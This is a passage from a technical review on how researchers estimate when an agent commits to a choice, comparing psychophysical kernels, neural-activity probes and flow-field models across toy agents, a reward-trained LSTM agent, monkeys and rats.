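The toy agents show how the kernel relates to the switch test. If each of the nine pieces of evidence is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the kernel at each step in both agents is exactly twice the probability that changing the sign of that piece alone would reverse the choice. For B, changing one piece reverses the choice only if the other eight sum to zero, which happens in 70 of 256 cases, or 27 percent. B's kernel is therefore 0.55 at every step.

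A locks at step 3 in 25 percent of trials, at step 5 in 19 percent, at step 7 in 14 percent and at step 9 in 11 percent. In the rest it never locks and uses its final total. Its kernel depends on whether the researcher averages all trials together or only those with the same commitment time:

| Steps | B, all trials | A, all trials | A, only trials that lock at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
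| 4 and 5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| 6 to 9 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0 |

In each trial where A locks, the influence of evidence stops abruptly. But A locks at different times in different trials, so averaging across trials turns these abrupt stops into a gradual decline. A's overall kernel never reaches zero, so an observer who dated commitment to when the kernel reaches zero would conclude that A never commits before the evidence ends.

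The slope is also hard to detect. With 1,000 trials, the kernel's standard error at each step is about 0.06, and A's kernel at the late steps is only about 0.12 below B's. But rerunning a single trial of A from each step would show exactly when its choice locked.

Even a clear slope has more than one possible cause. *Psychophysical reverse correlation* proves that when an agent adds up all the evidence without a bound, its kernel correctly reflects the weight it gives each moment. An agent like B that gave less weight to later evidence would therefore have a falling kernel without ever locking. *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making* explains that the standard models of evidence accumulation each produce a characteristic kernel. The kernel's shape can help rule out some models, but it can't identify the mechanism on its own.

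If subjects choose when to respond, researchers can reduce the smoothing by aligning trials to the response. *Movement characteristics impact decision-making and vice versa* does this for people who report their decisions by tapping a sequence with their fingers. The kernel rises to a peak some time before the response and then drops steeply. The paper takes the peak as the moment of commitment, and the gap between peak and response as the time needed to start the movement.

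Lining up trials at the movement helps date the commitment only to the extent that the timing of the movement depends on the timing of the commitment. When an agent waits for a go signal, lining up trials at the movement amounts to lining them up at the signal, so trials with different commitment times remain mixed together.

Lining up trials also selects them. The value of 2 at steps 4 and 5 in the table's last column arises because a trial can lock at step 5 only if both pieces favoured the side that A chose, not because A gives those pieces more weight. *Quantifying decision-making in dynamic, continuously evolving environments* found a related effect in simulations of a leaky accumulator. When the kernel was traced back from each response, the rate at which it faded depended mainly on the height of the decision threshold, and less on the leak that causes the model to lose old evidence.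 A higher threshold requires a longer run of favourable evidence, and this run shows up in the average.

When responses are delayed, the trials have to be aligned to a commitment time estimated independently of the movement. Luo and colleagues estimate it from neural activity. Even then, a kernel can miss evidence whose influence changes direction from trial to trial. In an agent like Beer's, the same piece of evidence might promote catching in one trial and avoiding in another, depending on where the agent is in its sweep. The two effects could cancel out in the average, so the kernel would be zero even though the choice was still open.

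## When does network activity first predict the choice?

A switch test has to disturb the trial, but a probe needs only recordings of the hidden state and the final choices. A researcher can measure how well the activity at each step predicts the choice, and take the first step that predicts it reliably as an estimate of when the decision formed.

### From the hidden state to a decision variable

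The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

DV(t) = β₀ + β₁ h₁(t) + ... + β_N h_N(t)

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−DV(t)))

Here h₁(t) to h_N(t) are the activities of the N units at step t, and training finds the numbers β that make the recorded choices most probable. The decision variable, DV, is the natural logarithm of the odds of right over left. At 0 the odds are even, at 3 they are about 20 to 1 for right (95 percent), and at −3 they are about 20 to 1 for left.

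A probe with hundreds of weights can fit chance patterns in its training trials, so researchers measure its accuracy on other trials. Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, trained probes on 90 percent of the trials in each recording session and tested them on the remaining 10 percent, repeating this for successive time windows. Accuracy on the held-out trials typically starts near 50 percent and climbs towards 100 percent as the movement approaches.

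For the toy agents A and B, we can calculate this curve exactly. Suppose the probe reads the total that the agent is holding, predicts right if it is positive and left if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. If each piece of evidence is the toss of a fair coin, the results at the odd steps are as follows (each even step gives the same accuracy as the step before it):

| Step | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Trials in which A has locked |
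|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 64% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 71% | 25% |
| 5 | 82% | 79% | 44% |
| 7 | 89% | 86% | 58% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The two curves stay within four percentage points of each other, although A has locked its choice in more than half of the trials by step 7 and B never locks. A rising accuracy curve therefore can't show whether an agent is committing or just collecting evidence.

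### Where to put the onset

The estimated onset also depends on the accuracy threshold. In these curves, a 75 percent threshold gives an onset of step 3 for A and step 5 for B, while an 85 percent threshold gives step 7 for both.

Many researchers instead look for the first time at which accuracy is significantly above chance, but this time can move earlier when they collect more trials, even if the agent is unchanged. With 100 test trials, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent is 5 percentage points, so 53 percent can't be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 trials, the standard error is half a point, and 53 percent is clearly above chance.

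Testing many moments also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent level, 100 tests on pure noise give about five "significant" results. One remedy is to require several significant results in a row. *Determining Monkey Free Choice Long before the Choice Is Made* (Marcos and Genovesio, 2016) reports only differences in activity that lasted at least three 100-millisecond windows. This rule also excludes briefer signals.

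Measuring activity in windows makes the date less precise. Neurons fire in brief spikes, so researchers must count them over a period, such as the 100 milliseconds that Kiani and colleagues used. If activity starts to favour one choice at 240 milliseconds, the change may already show up in a window from 150 to 250 milliseconds. The reported onset is then 150, 200 or 250 milliseconds, depending on whether the researcher labels the window by its start, middle or end. An artificial agent's units have an exact value at every step, so a probe doesn't need a window.

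Aligning trials to a different event can shift the onset even more. In *Recurrent processes support a cascade of hierarchical decisions* (Gwilliams and King, 2020), people pressed a left or right button to report which character they had seen. Brain activity predicted the button from 458 milliseconds after the stimulus when trials were aligned to the stimulus, and from 350 milliseconds before the press when they were aligned to the response. Average response times ranged from 624 to 690 milliseconds, so the second onset falls roughly 270 to 340 milliseconds after the stimulus, more than 100 milliseconds earlier than the first.

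An early onset may also reflect little more than how fast signals travel. *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues, 2021) reports that the accuracy of probes predicting the choice from motor areas rose above baseline about 175 milliseconds after moving dots appeared in one monkey and 215 milliseconds in another. It separately estimates that motion on the screen takes 170 to 180 milliseconds to affect those areas. In the first monkey, the probe therefore predicted the choice almost as soon as any information about the dots could have arrived, when deliberation had barely started.

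### Training at one time and testing at another

A researcher can train a new probe for every step, or train one probe and apply it to all of them. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* describes *temporal generalization*, which combines these approaches by training a probe at each time and testing it at every time. The results form a grid of training times against testing times. No probe should be tested on its own training trials, even at other times. The grid's diagonal is the ordinary accuracy curve. High accuracy across a broad square means that the same weights work throughout that period and the code for the choice is stable. If accuracy is high only in a narrow band along the diagonal, the network keeps the choice but the activity pattern that represents it keeps changing.

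A single probe can mislead when the memory rotates, as in the earlier example. If the probe learned to read only the first unit, its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent after a quarter turn and to zero after half a turn. An observer might conclude that the agent had forgotten its choice and then changed its mind, but new probes trained at each step would read the choice perfectly throughout.

A probe trained at one time may fail at a later time because the code has changed, or because the noise has grown while the code stayed the same. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that inferring a changed code from this failure assumes stable noise.

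In Peixoto and colleagues' monkeys, probes trained while the dots were visible worked well around the go cue, and vice versa. Probes trained during the reach did poorly at other times. The code for the choice therefore seems to have stayed fairly stable during viewing and waiting, then changed when the movement began. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* similarly reports that the code in a frontal area stayed the same across moments when a model of the rats' behaviour predicted a change of mind. If the code were not stable, a reversal in it could be mistaken for a reversal in the choice.

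The onset also depends on what the probe is trained to predict. According to *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, activity in monkeys first represented the perceptual answer and later, along a separate dimension, the movement that would report it. A probe trained only on the movement would have missed the earlier stage and dated the decision too late.

### Asking the monkey for its choice early

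In an experiment by Kiani and colleagues, two monkeys watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds, waited for an unpredictable period, and reported the direction with an eye movement when a central spot disappeared (the go cue). Electrodes recorded from 100 to 250 units (single neurons or small clusters) at once in a frontal area. Predictions of the monkey's choice from the units' combined activity started to become more accurate about 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared, roughly 900 milliseconds before the earliest possible go cue. Just before the cue, accuracy averaged 86 percent, compared with 56 percent for a typical single unit.

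In some trials the decision variable changed sign partway through. This could have been a change of mind or an error by the probe. If a probe is wrong in 20 percent of trials at each of two moments, and the errors are independent, its predictions will differ between those moments in 32 percent of trials even if the animal never changes its mind.

A monkey can't know in advance whether a delay will be short or long, so its neural activity before the first possible go cue should mean the same in both cases. The choices in short-delay trials therefore show what the monkey would have chosen if the experimenters had stopped a long trial at that point. The probe predicted the choice with 76 percent accuracy in the trials with the shortest delays and 87 percent in those with the longest. The sign of the decision variable was thus a fair guide to the monkey's current preference, but it was wrong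 often enough that some apparent changes of mind must have been spurious.

As in earlier studies of behaviour, the changes were also more common when the motion was weak, went from wrong to right more often than the reverse, and became rarer as the delay went on. While the dots were on screen, however, the timing of the changes depended on the criterion. When Kiani and colleagues required the sign to hold for longer on either side of a change, the decline in changes late in the display shrank or disappeared.

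Peixoto and colleagues made the check more direct by computing the decision variable during the trial. Their probe used the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity from two motor areas and updated every 10 milliseconds. When the decision variable reached a preset value between 0.5 and 5 in either direction, the computer removed the dots within 34 milliseconds, and the monkey had to reach for a target immediately. The proportion of choices that matched the prediction differed from the logistic formula's value by less than 2 percentage points on average. A decision variable of 3 therefore meant that the monkey would choose the predicted side about 95 percent of the time if asked at that moment.

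The computer then waited for a change of sign that met preset criteria for size and duration, and stopped the dots when it found one. This produced 2,712 candidate changes of mind. One monkey's choices matched the new side about as often as the formula predicted, with an average error of 3.8 points. For the other monkey, the average error was 9.3 points, because the new preference was less reliable than its size suggested. The reversal itself apparently also affected that monkey's choices.

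These trials confirm only the preference after the reversal. Each trial can be stopped only once, so the evidence for the earlier preference comes from other trials, in which the computer stopped the dots at a preset value. Together, the two sets of trials are strong evidence that many of the changes were real.

A third experiment tested how easily new evidence could still change the choice. When the decision variable reached a value from 1 to 4, the dots moved slightly more to the left or right for 200 milliseconds. These pulses had less effect on the choice when the decision variable was already large. That alone would not distinguish A from B, since a pulse of fixed size rarely reverses a large total even when the agent is still adding evidence. But the pulses also moved the decision variable itself less, which simple addition doesn't predict. They had less effect later in the trial as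 well, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the decision variable. Peixoto and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had a decision bound that fell with time. Because the pulses were deliberately weak, the experiment can't show that the monkeys would have resisted stronger evidence.

### An artificial agent that judges moving dots

Wispinski and colleagues asked whether an artificial agent would develop a similar process if it learned only from rewards. Their agent saw short sequences of noisy images in which seven dots drifted left or right. On each frame a dot either moved in the correct direction or jumped to a random place, and the probability of moving correctly, called coherence, ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned nothing. (For answers outside the display, the paper gives −0.1 in one place and +0.1 in another. The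 agents learned to hold back, which fits a penalty.)

The images passed through a layer of motion filters to 128 LSTM units, and further layers turned the LSTM activity into an action. One version of the agent answered with simulated eye movements. The other controlled the shoulder and elbow of a simulated arm and had to touch one of two targets.

The agents could answer whenever they were ready, and the dots disappeared as soon as an eye-movement agent answered. The study therefore shows how a choice develops before a free response, but not whether activity would hold that choice through an imposed delay.

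The eye-movement agents were right 93 percent of the time on average, compared with 80 percent for a hand-built model that used a single step of motion. Agents trained to value later rewards more highly responded more slowly and more accurately, so response timing depended on training as well as on the dots. About 75 percent of the motion-filter outputs reflected the current strength and direction of motion. The activity of about 73 percent of the LSTM units changed at a rate that depended on coherence, as it would if they were adding up evidence, and some units reached a roughly fixed level just before the response. That level seemed to fall over the course of a trial, much like the bound Peixoto and colleagues inferred in monkeys.

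Two sets of comparison agents suggest what this process requires. Agents trained only on noise-free dots did no better on average than the one-step model when tested with noise. Agents with an ordinary layer in place of the LSTM beat that model, learned faster than the recurrent agents and behaved much like them. But their activity predicted the choice only in the single step before the response, which suggests that they waited for one extreme sample. The time of the response gives the time of the decision to within a step for an agent that waits like this, but not for the recurrent agents, because their preference builds up over many steps.

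The comparison also shows that beating the one-step model is poor evidence of accumulation. That model had to use whatever sample it received, but an agent without recurrence can wait for a good one.

### Changes of mind in the artificial agent

To look for changes of mind, Wispinski and colleagues trained a probe on one representative agent's LSTM activity, using only the step at which it responded, and then applied the probe to all earlier steps. Using the same probe throughout puts the readings on a consistent scale, but it assumes that the network encodes the choice the same way before the response as it does during it. A weak early reading could mean either that the agent had no preference yet or that it stored one in a different pattern.

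For the same reason, the artificial agent's decision variable can rank moments by preference but doesn't give the probability of a choice. When the dots appeared, it averaged 2.2, which the logistic formula converts to a 90 percent chance of right. Yet the agent had seen no evidence, and its more common choice made up only 50.9 percent of its responses. The researchers therefore took 2.2 as the neutral point. They counted a change of mind only if the decision variable had been at least 10 units from that point, on the side opposite the final choice, for four steps in a row, or about 22 milliseconds. Before a final choice of left, it had to reach at least 12.2, which would mean odds of about 200,000 to 1 for right if taken literally. Peixoto and colleagues, by contrast, had checked that the formula gave the right probabilities at intermediate moments in their earlier study.

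By this criterion, changes of mind were more common on harder trials, and more of them corrected an error than introduced one. This resembles the monkey results, but noise in the probe could produce some of the same pattern. The decision variable stays near neutral for longer on hard trials, so noise is more likely to push it from one side to the other. Because most trials end with a correct choice, a spurious early reading for the wrong side will usually look like a correction. Noise is a less likely explanation, though, because the criterion required large swings. A more convincing test would be to stop the agent at the moment of a reversal and make it answer, as Peixoto and colleagues did with monkeys.

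Changes of mind were visible in the arm's movement, without a probe. Both the ten arm agents and a comparison group of 13 people sometimes started towards one target and switched to the other in mid-reach, more often when the dots were harder to judge. Switches to the correct target clearly outnumbered switches away from it in people, but the difference was only just statistically significant in the agents. In these trials, movement began before the final decision. Training may have encouraged the agents to move early, because they earned a small extra reward at every step for having the fingertip further forward.

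### When a probe reads something other than a commitment

A probe may predict the choice from a bias that existed before the evidence. Marcos and Genovesio's monkeys chose among three targets. If the stimulus matched the one in the previous trial, they had to return to the previous target, and if it differed, they could pick either of the other two. Prefrontal activity just before the stimulus predicted these free picks with more than the 33 percent accuracy expected from guessing among three. But the monkeys could not have committed by then, since a third of the trials required the previous target, and they chose it correctly in about nine out of ten of those. The 33 percent benchmark is also too low, because a monkey that follows the rule never makes a free pick of the previous target. A probe that could read only that target from memory would reach 50 percent by guessing between the other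 two.

*Prefrontal cortex represents heuristics that shape choice bias* (Mochol, Kiani and Moreno-Bote, 2021) likewise reports that prefrontal activity revealed monkeys' biases before the stimulus, and that the bias initially offset the decision variable. The premotor activity that Boucher and colleagues recorded did not predict the choice before the stimulus. Because these results differ, researchers need to measure in each experiment how accurately activity predicts the choice before the evidence appears. They can also compare only trials that followed the same choice and outcome. In an artificial agent, they can start every trial from the same hidden state, as Wispinski and colleagues did by setting the LSTM state to zero.

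The probe may also be detecting the evidence. If an agent is right in 88 percent of trials, a probe that detects only which way the dots are moving will predict 88 percent of its choices without detecting any preference. It will be wrong in every error trial, so researchers test those trials separately. Peixoto and colleagues' probe was less accurate in error trials than in correct ones with equally strong motion. This is hard to interpret, because the monkeys may have been less decided in the error trials, or may have leaned towards the correct side before choosing the wrong one. At the highest coherence, one monkey made only one error, so the test has little power when the task is easy.

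Another control is to match trials on evidence. Peixoto and colleagues found that the motion actually shown on the screen predicted 72 to 75 percent of choices. Adding the average decision variable for that coherence and moment improved this by 2 to 3 percentage points, and adding the trial's own decision variable improved it by more than 10. The probe therefore picked up information about the choice that the motion didn't explain.

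If an agent has no internal noise, trials with identical evidence and starting states all end in the same choice, so matching trials on both leaves nothing to predict. The researcher can instead compare how well the hidden state and the running total of the evidence predict the choice. After step 9, the total predicts all of B's choices but only 96 percent of A's, because A sometimes locks before the total changes sign. A's hidden state predicts all of A's choices. When the hidden state predicts better than the total, it shows that the agent is not just adding up everything it receives.

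To measure how accurate a probe can be by chance, the researcher randomly shuffles the recorded choices among trials, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times. Chance accuracy can exceed 50 percent. For example, if an agent goes right in 60 percent of trials, a probe can score 60 percent by always predicting right. Shuffling only among trials with the same evidence also tests whether the probe predicts the choice better than the evidence alone does. A significant result does not show that the choice is already fixed, or that the activity the probe reads has much causal effect on it.

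Even a true preference can be reversed. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* trained a probe on trials with only one available target, then used it to decode monkeys' intentions when they were free to choose between two. Most choices formed quickly and didn't waver, but some reversed, and in other trials no clear plan formed for a while. How often reversals appear also depends on where the recording is made. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* found that apparent changes of mind were common in one brain region and rare in another, so a recording from only the second region might have suggested that the rats seldom reconsidered.

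With a simulated agent, the researcher can save the state when the probe first confidently predicts the choice, then run both tests described earlier from that state. Giving the go signal immediately shows whether the agent already favours the predicted side, provided it can respond that early. Presenting strong contrary evidence shows whether the agent can still change its choice.

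## Can a change in the network's dynamics mark commitment?

A probe can read a preference from the hidden state but can't show whether further evidence could still change that preference. If researchers could measure how strongly the evidence moves the network's activity at each moment, they might see directly when agent A locks its choice, without having to reverse the evidence or wait for the movement.

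### Two sources of change

Let z be a short list of numbers, often only two, that summarises the network's activity at one moment, and let u be the evidence arriving at that moment. F(z, u) is the change in z that follows. It has two parts:

internal part = F(z, 0)

input-driven part = F(z, u) − F(z, 0)

The internal part is the change that would happen with no evidence, and the input-driven part is what the evidence adds.

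In the toy agents, z is the running total. B's input-driven part always equals the latest piece of evidence. A's does too until the total reaches 3 or −3, after which it is zero. The internal part is zero in both agents because the total doesn't change when no evidence arrives.

In a network with attractors, the internal part matters as well. Here are both parts for the self-exciting unit described earlier, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u), when it receives evidence of −0.6:

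| Activity h | Internal part | Input-driven part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| 0.96 (at rest) | 0 | −0.09 |

When the unit is at zero, the evidence causes all of its change. At 0.5, the unit also drives itself towards its resting value, and the same evidence has less effect. At the resting value, the evidence has only about a sixth of its original effect. Commitment should therefore appear as a shift from change driven by the evidence to change driven by the network itself. The fall in evidence-driven change is essential, because commitment means that further evidence no longer changes the choice. Network-driven change is not essential, since A commits without it.

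The split measures how far evidence moves the activity now, which may not show what the evidence would do if it continued. When the unit is at rest, inputs of −0.5 and −0.6 move it by almost the same amount at the first step (−0.07 and −0.09), although only −0.6 would eventually reverse it. During a silent wait, no evidence arrives, so all change counts as internal whether or not the agent has committed. The split then can't identify commitment unless the researcher can work out what evidence would have done.

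### Rats listening to clicks

Luo and colleagues looked for this shift in rats that heard clicks from the left and right and earned water by turning to the side with more. A rat had to keep its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds. The clicks started 0.5 to 1.3 seconds into this period and always stopped at its end, so they lasted between 0.2 and 1 second. They came at an average of 40 per second, divided between the sides in ratios from 39:1 (easy) to 26:14 (hard). A rat could therefore decide while the clicks were still playing, but could not act on its choice until they stopped.

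The clicks came at random times, so the recordings contained the activity needed to separate the two parts of the dynamics. Activity just after a click helps to reveal the input-driven part, and activity in the gaps between clicks helps to reveal the internal part.

The researchers recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum in 12 rats, with an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session. They fitted a model called FINDR, which uses a small set of numbers, z, to explain the firing of all the neurons at once. Each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a baseline, passed through a function that keeps the result positive. A neural network learns F. The fitting used only the spikes and click times, not the rats' choices, and made no assumptions about attractors or bounds. Two numbers were enough to describe the activity well.

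The result is a flow field, a map with an arrow at each value of z showing which way the activity would move and how fast. Near the centre of the map, where trials begin, the arrows for the internal dynamics are short, and the activity moves mainly because the clicks push it along one line. Towards the left and right edges, the internal arrows grow longer than the arrows for the clicks and point largely perpendicular to them. In a typical trial, the activity moves out along the line of the clicks and then turns.

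This pattern was consistent across the 27 sessions that had enough neurons, enough trials and accurate enough behaviour. Luo and colleagues also tested a restricted version of the model that allowed only three established accounts, all based on line attractors or a pair of point attractors, but it fitted the recordings less well. In those accounts, internal dynamics matter from the start because they keep pulling the activity back towards a line. Early in individual trials, the rats' neural activity moved away from the line without being pulled back.

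"Internal" here covers everything except the clicks. *BRAID* (2025), which presents another method for separating internal dynamics from the effects of input, points out that a model that leaves out an input can mistake that input's dynamics for internal ones. The choice might have become fixed in another region, which then sent a signal to the recorded ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that input from the midbrain might cause the turn. The flow fields are therefore evidence that the clicks lose their influence on the recorded regions, but not that the commitment happens there.

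### A commitment time for each trial

To date commitment on individual trials, Luo and colleagues built a simpler model with more statistical power. It has a single decision variable, which follows the drift-diffusion model until it reaches a bound and then stays there, as A's total does. The model adds a second weight for each neuron, so that each expresses the decision variable with one weight before the bound is reached and another afterward. All the neurons switch weights at the same moment.

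Suppose the bound is at 3, and two neurons have these weights:

| | Weight before the bound | Weight at the bound | Signal at 2.9 | Signal at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The pattern of activity has changed completely, even though the decision variable has barely moved. With many neurons, we can date a switch like this far more precisely than we could from the clicks and the choice alone.

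The model has three parameters for the decision variable (the height of the bound, the noise in each click and the average starting point) and 19 for each neuron. The researchers fitted them all jointly to the spikes and choices in each session. The fitted model gives the probability that the decision variable has reached a bound at each 10-millisecond step of a trial. The estimated commitment time is the step at which this probability exceeds 0.8.

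The method found a commitment time in 34.7 percent of trials. These times varied widely and were not tied to the start or end of the clicks or to the rat's movement. Some came more than a second before the rat left the port, so measuring when the rat moved could not have revealed them.

If the estimated commitment times are right, later clicks should not affect the choice. To test this, Luo and colleagues used the 9,397 of 55,057 trials (17 percent) in which clicks played for at least 0.2 seconds both before and after the estimated time. They aligned these trials to the estimated commitment time and calculated the psychophysical kernel with a logistic regression. The weight of the clicks fell abruptly to about zero after the commitment time. When they aligned the trials to the start of the clicks instead, the kernel was smooth, just as averaging over different locking times smoothed A's kernel.

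On this evidence, rats sometimes behave like A and stop using the evidence before it ends.

### What the behavioural check adds

The simpler model assumes a bound, so fitting it produces an estimate of the bound's height whether or not the rat has one. The flow fields partly address this problem, because they show the clicks losing influence even though the fitting assumed no bound. In the vast majority of sessions, the simpler model fitted better than an alternative in which neurons keep the same weights throughout. Both models have a bound, so this comparison supports the switch in weights but doesn't test the bound.

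A more serious problem is that the probability of having reached a bound is estimated from the rat's final choice as well as the clicks and spikes. In the model, the decision variable can never leave a bound, and its final sign determines the choice. A trial that ends in a left turn can therefore never count as committed to right, however strongly the activity pointed that way. If a rat seemed to commit to right, then heard more clicks and went left, the trial would show later evidence still changing the choice, but the method would either assign a later commitment to left or find none.

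The toy agents show how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that B locks when its total reaches 3 or −3, and selects the trials in which this first happens at step 5. If each piece of evidence is the toss of a fair coin, the difference between the average evidence in right and left trials is:

| Trials | Steps 4 and 5 | Steps 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| B, all trials | 0.55 | 0.55 |
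| B, total first reaches 3 or −3 at step 5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| B, the same trials without those in which the choice later reversed | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| A, locks at step 5 | 2.00 | 0 |

B never locks, but its kernel drops steeply after step 5 because only one in 16 of these trials later reverses. Leaving out the reversals makes B look almost the same as A.

The logistic regression that Luo and colleagues used gives some protection, because it estimates the weight of the evidence at each moment while holding the evidence at other moments fixed. If it were applied to all the trials in which B's total first reaches 3 or −3 at step 5, it would show that later evidence still affects the choice. But once the trials with reversals are excluded, the evidence at steps 4 and 5 predicts every choice, so later evidence can't improve the prediction.

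The check still rules out the possibility that the switch in activity is unrelated to how rats use evidence, because clicks after the switch would then have kept much of their weight. The drop in their weight is good evidence that ordinary clicks rarely change the choice after the switch, but weaker evidence that they could not have changed it. Estimating the time of the switch without using the final choice would make the test more independent. A switch test, with strong contrary clicks played as soon as the activity switches, would be stronger still.

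The method detected no commitment in about 65 percent of trials. In some, the clicks may have ended before the rat reached a bound. In others, the rat may have committed, but its neural activity was too ambiguous to raise the probability of commitment above 0.8. Luo and colleagues report that rats were less accurate in trials without a detected commitment, and that detection was more common when the evidence was strong. Both results fit their model, but B would produce them too. If each piece of evidence is correct with probability 0.6, B's total reaches 3 or −3 at some point in 73 percent of trials. B is right in 78 percent of those trials and in 60 percent of the rest. If each piece is correct with probability 0.8, B's total reaches 3 or −3 in 95 percent of trials.

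The researchers also detected commitment less often in the rats than in trials they simulated from the fitted model. Real commitments may be harder to detect than simulated ones, or the rats may have committed less often than the model implies.

### A second analysis of the same recordings

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) tested the proposed shift with a different method. It reduced the activity in each of the 115 sessions to eight dimensions, x, and fitted a linear model:

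x(t+1) = M x(t) + N u(t)

M describes how the activity changes by itself, and N describes the effect of the clicks. The largest eigenvalue of M is the fraction of the most persistent disturbance that remains after each step. This fraction was about 0.90 before the commitment times that Luo and colleagues had estimated, and it rose to about 0.93 by 250 milliseconds after them. Each step lasts 25 milliseconds, so a disturbance would take about 160 milliseconds to halve before commitment and about 240 milliseconds after it.

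The change was small and uneven. The median rise per session was 0.016, and the factor rose in 75 of the 115 sessions. The rise was smaller when trials were aligned to the start of the clicks, although this difference depended on the time windows compared. The result still supports part of the original account, since the activity seems to hold its state longer after commitment.

Contrary to expectation, the share of the variance in the next state that the clicks explained rose from 0.055 before commitment to 0.074 after it. It peaked about 75 milliseconds after the estimated commitment time, then declined. By this measure, the clicks never dominated, even at the beginning of the trial, because their share stayed below 0.08 throughout while the activity's own past explained a further 0.27 or so.

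Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues first removed a changing baseline from each neuron and kept only neurons whose firing distinguished the two choices, a median of about 10 percent per session. The reanalysis pooled about 36,000 units, and much of their activity may have had little to do with the clicks. Whether the dynamics count as "input-driven" or "internal" therefore depends partly on which neurons and which measure are chosen. The reanalysis also doesn't independently confirm the commitment times, because it used those times to align its trials.

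### When movement follows at once

*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) found a similar turn in monkeys that could respond whenever they liked. Fifteen tokens jumped one at a time from a central circle to one of two targets, and the monkey had to guess which target would end up with more. After the monkey reached a target, the remaining tokens jumped faster, so an early guess saved time.

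The researchers recorded 736 neurons, most of them in the premotor and primary motor cortex. Four dimensions accounted for 80 percent of the variance in activity. One followed the evidence closely until the estimated time of commitment and afterwards reflected only the choice. During deliberation, the activity moved over a thin, roughly triangular surface, shifting sideways with the evidence and upwards with a growing urgency to respond. At commitment, it left the surface at one of two edges and followed a path specific to the choice made, roughly at right angles to the surface. Because the edges ran diagonally to the evidence and urgency directions, no single firing rate marked commitment.

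This appears to closely resemble the turn in the rats, but it can't date the decision. Thura and colleagues placed commitment 280 milliseconds before movement in every trial, based on reaction times in a task where monkeys waited for a signal. They then aligned the trials to the movement and averaged them. Because the interval between commitment and movement was fixed, we can't tell whether the activity leaves the surface because the monkey has committed or because it is about to move. The rats' task helps to separate these explanations because the estimated commitment and the movement could be more than a second apart.

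Whether a change is visible at commitment also depends on the brain region recorded. In the prefrontal cortex, activity followed the evidence but hardly changed at commitment. In the globus pallidus, an output structure of the basal ganglia, activity reflected urgency during deliberation and was unrelated to the evidence until the monkeys made their choice. A researcher who recorded only from the prefrontal cortex might have concluded that the monkeys never committed.

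When an agent can respond at any time, something has to end its deliberation. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) looked for this mechanism in two monkeys that judged moving dots and answered with an eye movement as soon as they were ready. The researchers recorded simultaneously from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a cortical region whose activity builds up with evidence, and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps generate eye movements.

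Averaged over trials, activity in LIP and the colliculus looked alike. In single trials, LIP activity drifted up and down like a running total of evidence, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts. A large burst began about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement. A brief pulse of extra motion affected LIP for several hundred milliseconds but the colliculus much more briefly. Stine and colleagues proposed that the colliculus applies the decision threshold to the evidence total in LIP, and that the burst signals that the total has crossed it.

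To test this, they injected one side of the colliculus with a drug that silences neurons. If silencing impairs the threshold for one of the two answers, the monkey should need more evidence before giving that answer. It should choose that answer less often, take longer when it does, and become more sensitive to the strength of the motion. The researchers found all three effects. In their fitted model, the threshold for that answer was 32 percent higher after the drug, compared with 7 percent higher after an injection of salt water. The affected answers took 0.18 seconds longer on average, while eye movements to a target after a delay took only 0.05 seconds longer, so slower movement can't explain the whole effect. LIP activity also built up for longer and was about 28 percent higher just before the decision ended, which suggests that the threshold operates downstream of LIP.

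Unlike the recordings from rats, this evidence is causal. But the same burst ends the decision and launches the movement, so we can't tell from it what happens when an agent has to wait. The burst might then appear only after the go signal, long after commitment. Luo and colleagues note that activity around commitment in their rats looked quite different from a ramp followed by a burst. Even in the free-response task, a burst did not reliably mark commitment. In 10.4 percent of trials, the colliculus produced a burst without an eye movement, and deliberation continued.

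### Ramps and steps

If activity jumps at commitment, a researcher can date the jump, but a gradual rise may have no distinct moment to date. Latimer and colleagues reported in 2015 that single-trial activity in LIP moved in discrete steps, which challenged the usual view that it ramps gradually. In 2019 Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues described both stepping and nonlinear ramping in LIP neurons.

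Activity averaged across trials can't show whether a unit switches on abruptly or gradually. Suppose a unit in agent A is silent until A locks and then switches on. Because A locks at different times in different trials, the unit's average activity rises gradually, even though the unit has no intermediate value in any single trial.

Single trials are hard to study with one neuron because it fires few spikes. Stine and colleagues instead averaged the activity of groups of 9 to 34 simultaneously recorded LIP neurons that preferred the same target location. On single trials, this average approximated a noisy running total. They say a companion paper, *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, shows that this signal determines both the choice and the response time. This supports gradual accumulation in LIP. However, if each neuron steps at a different time,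 averaging over neurons can hide the steps, just as averaging over trials can.

In *The geometry of the neural state space of decisions*, Monsalve-Mercado and Miller also analysed large groups of LIP neurons. In their analysis, activity goes through a noisy deliberation stage and then leaves it, so gradual accumulation and a later transition can occur in the same area.

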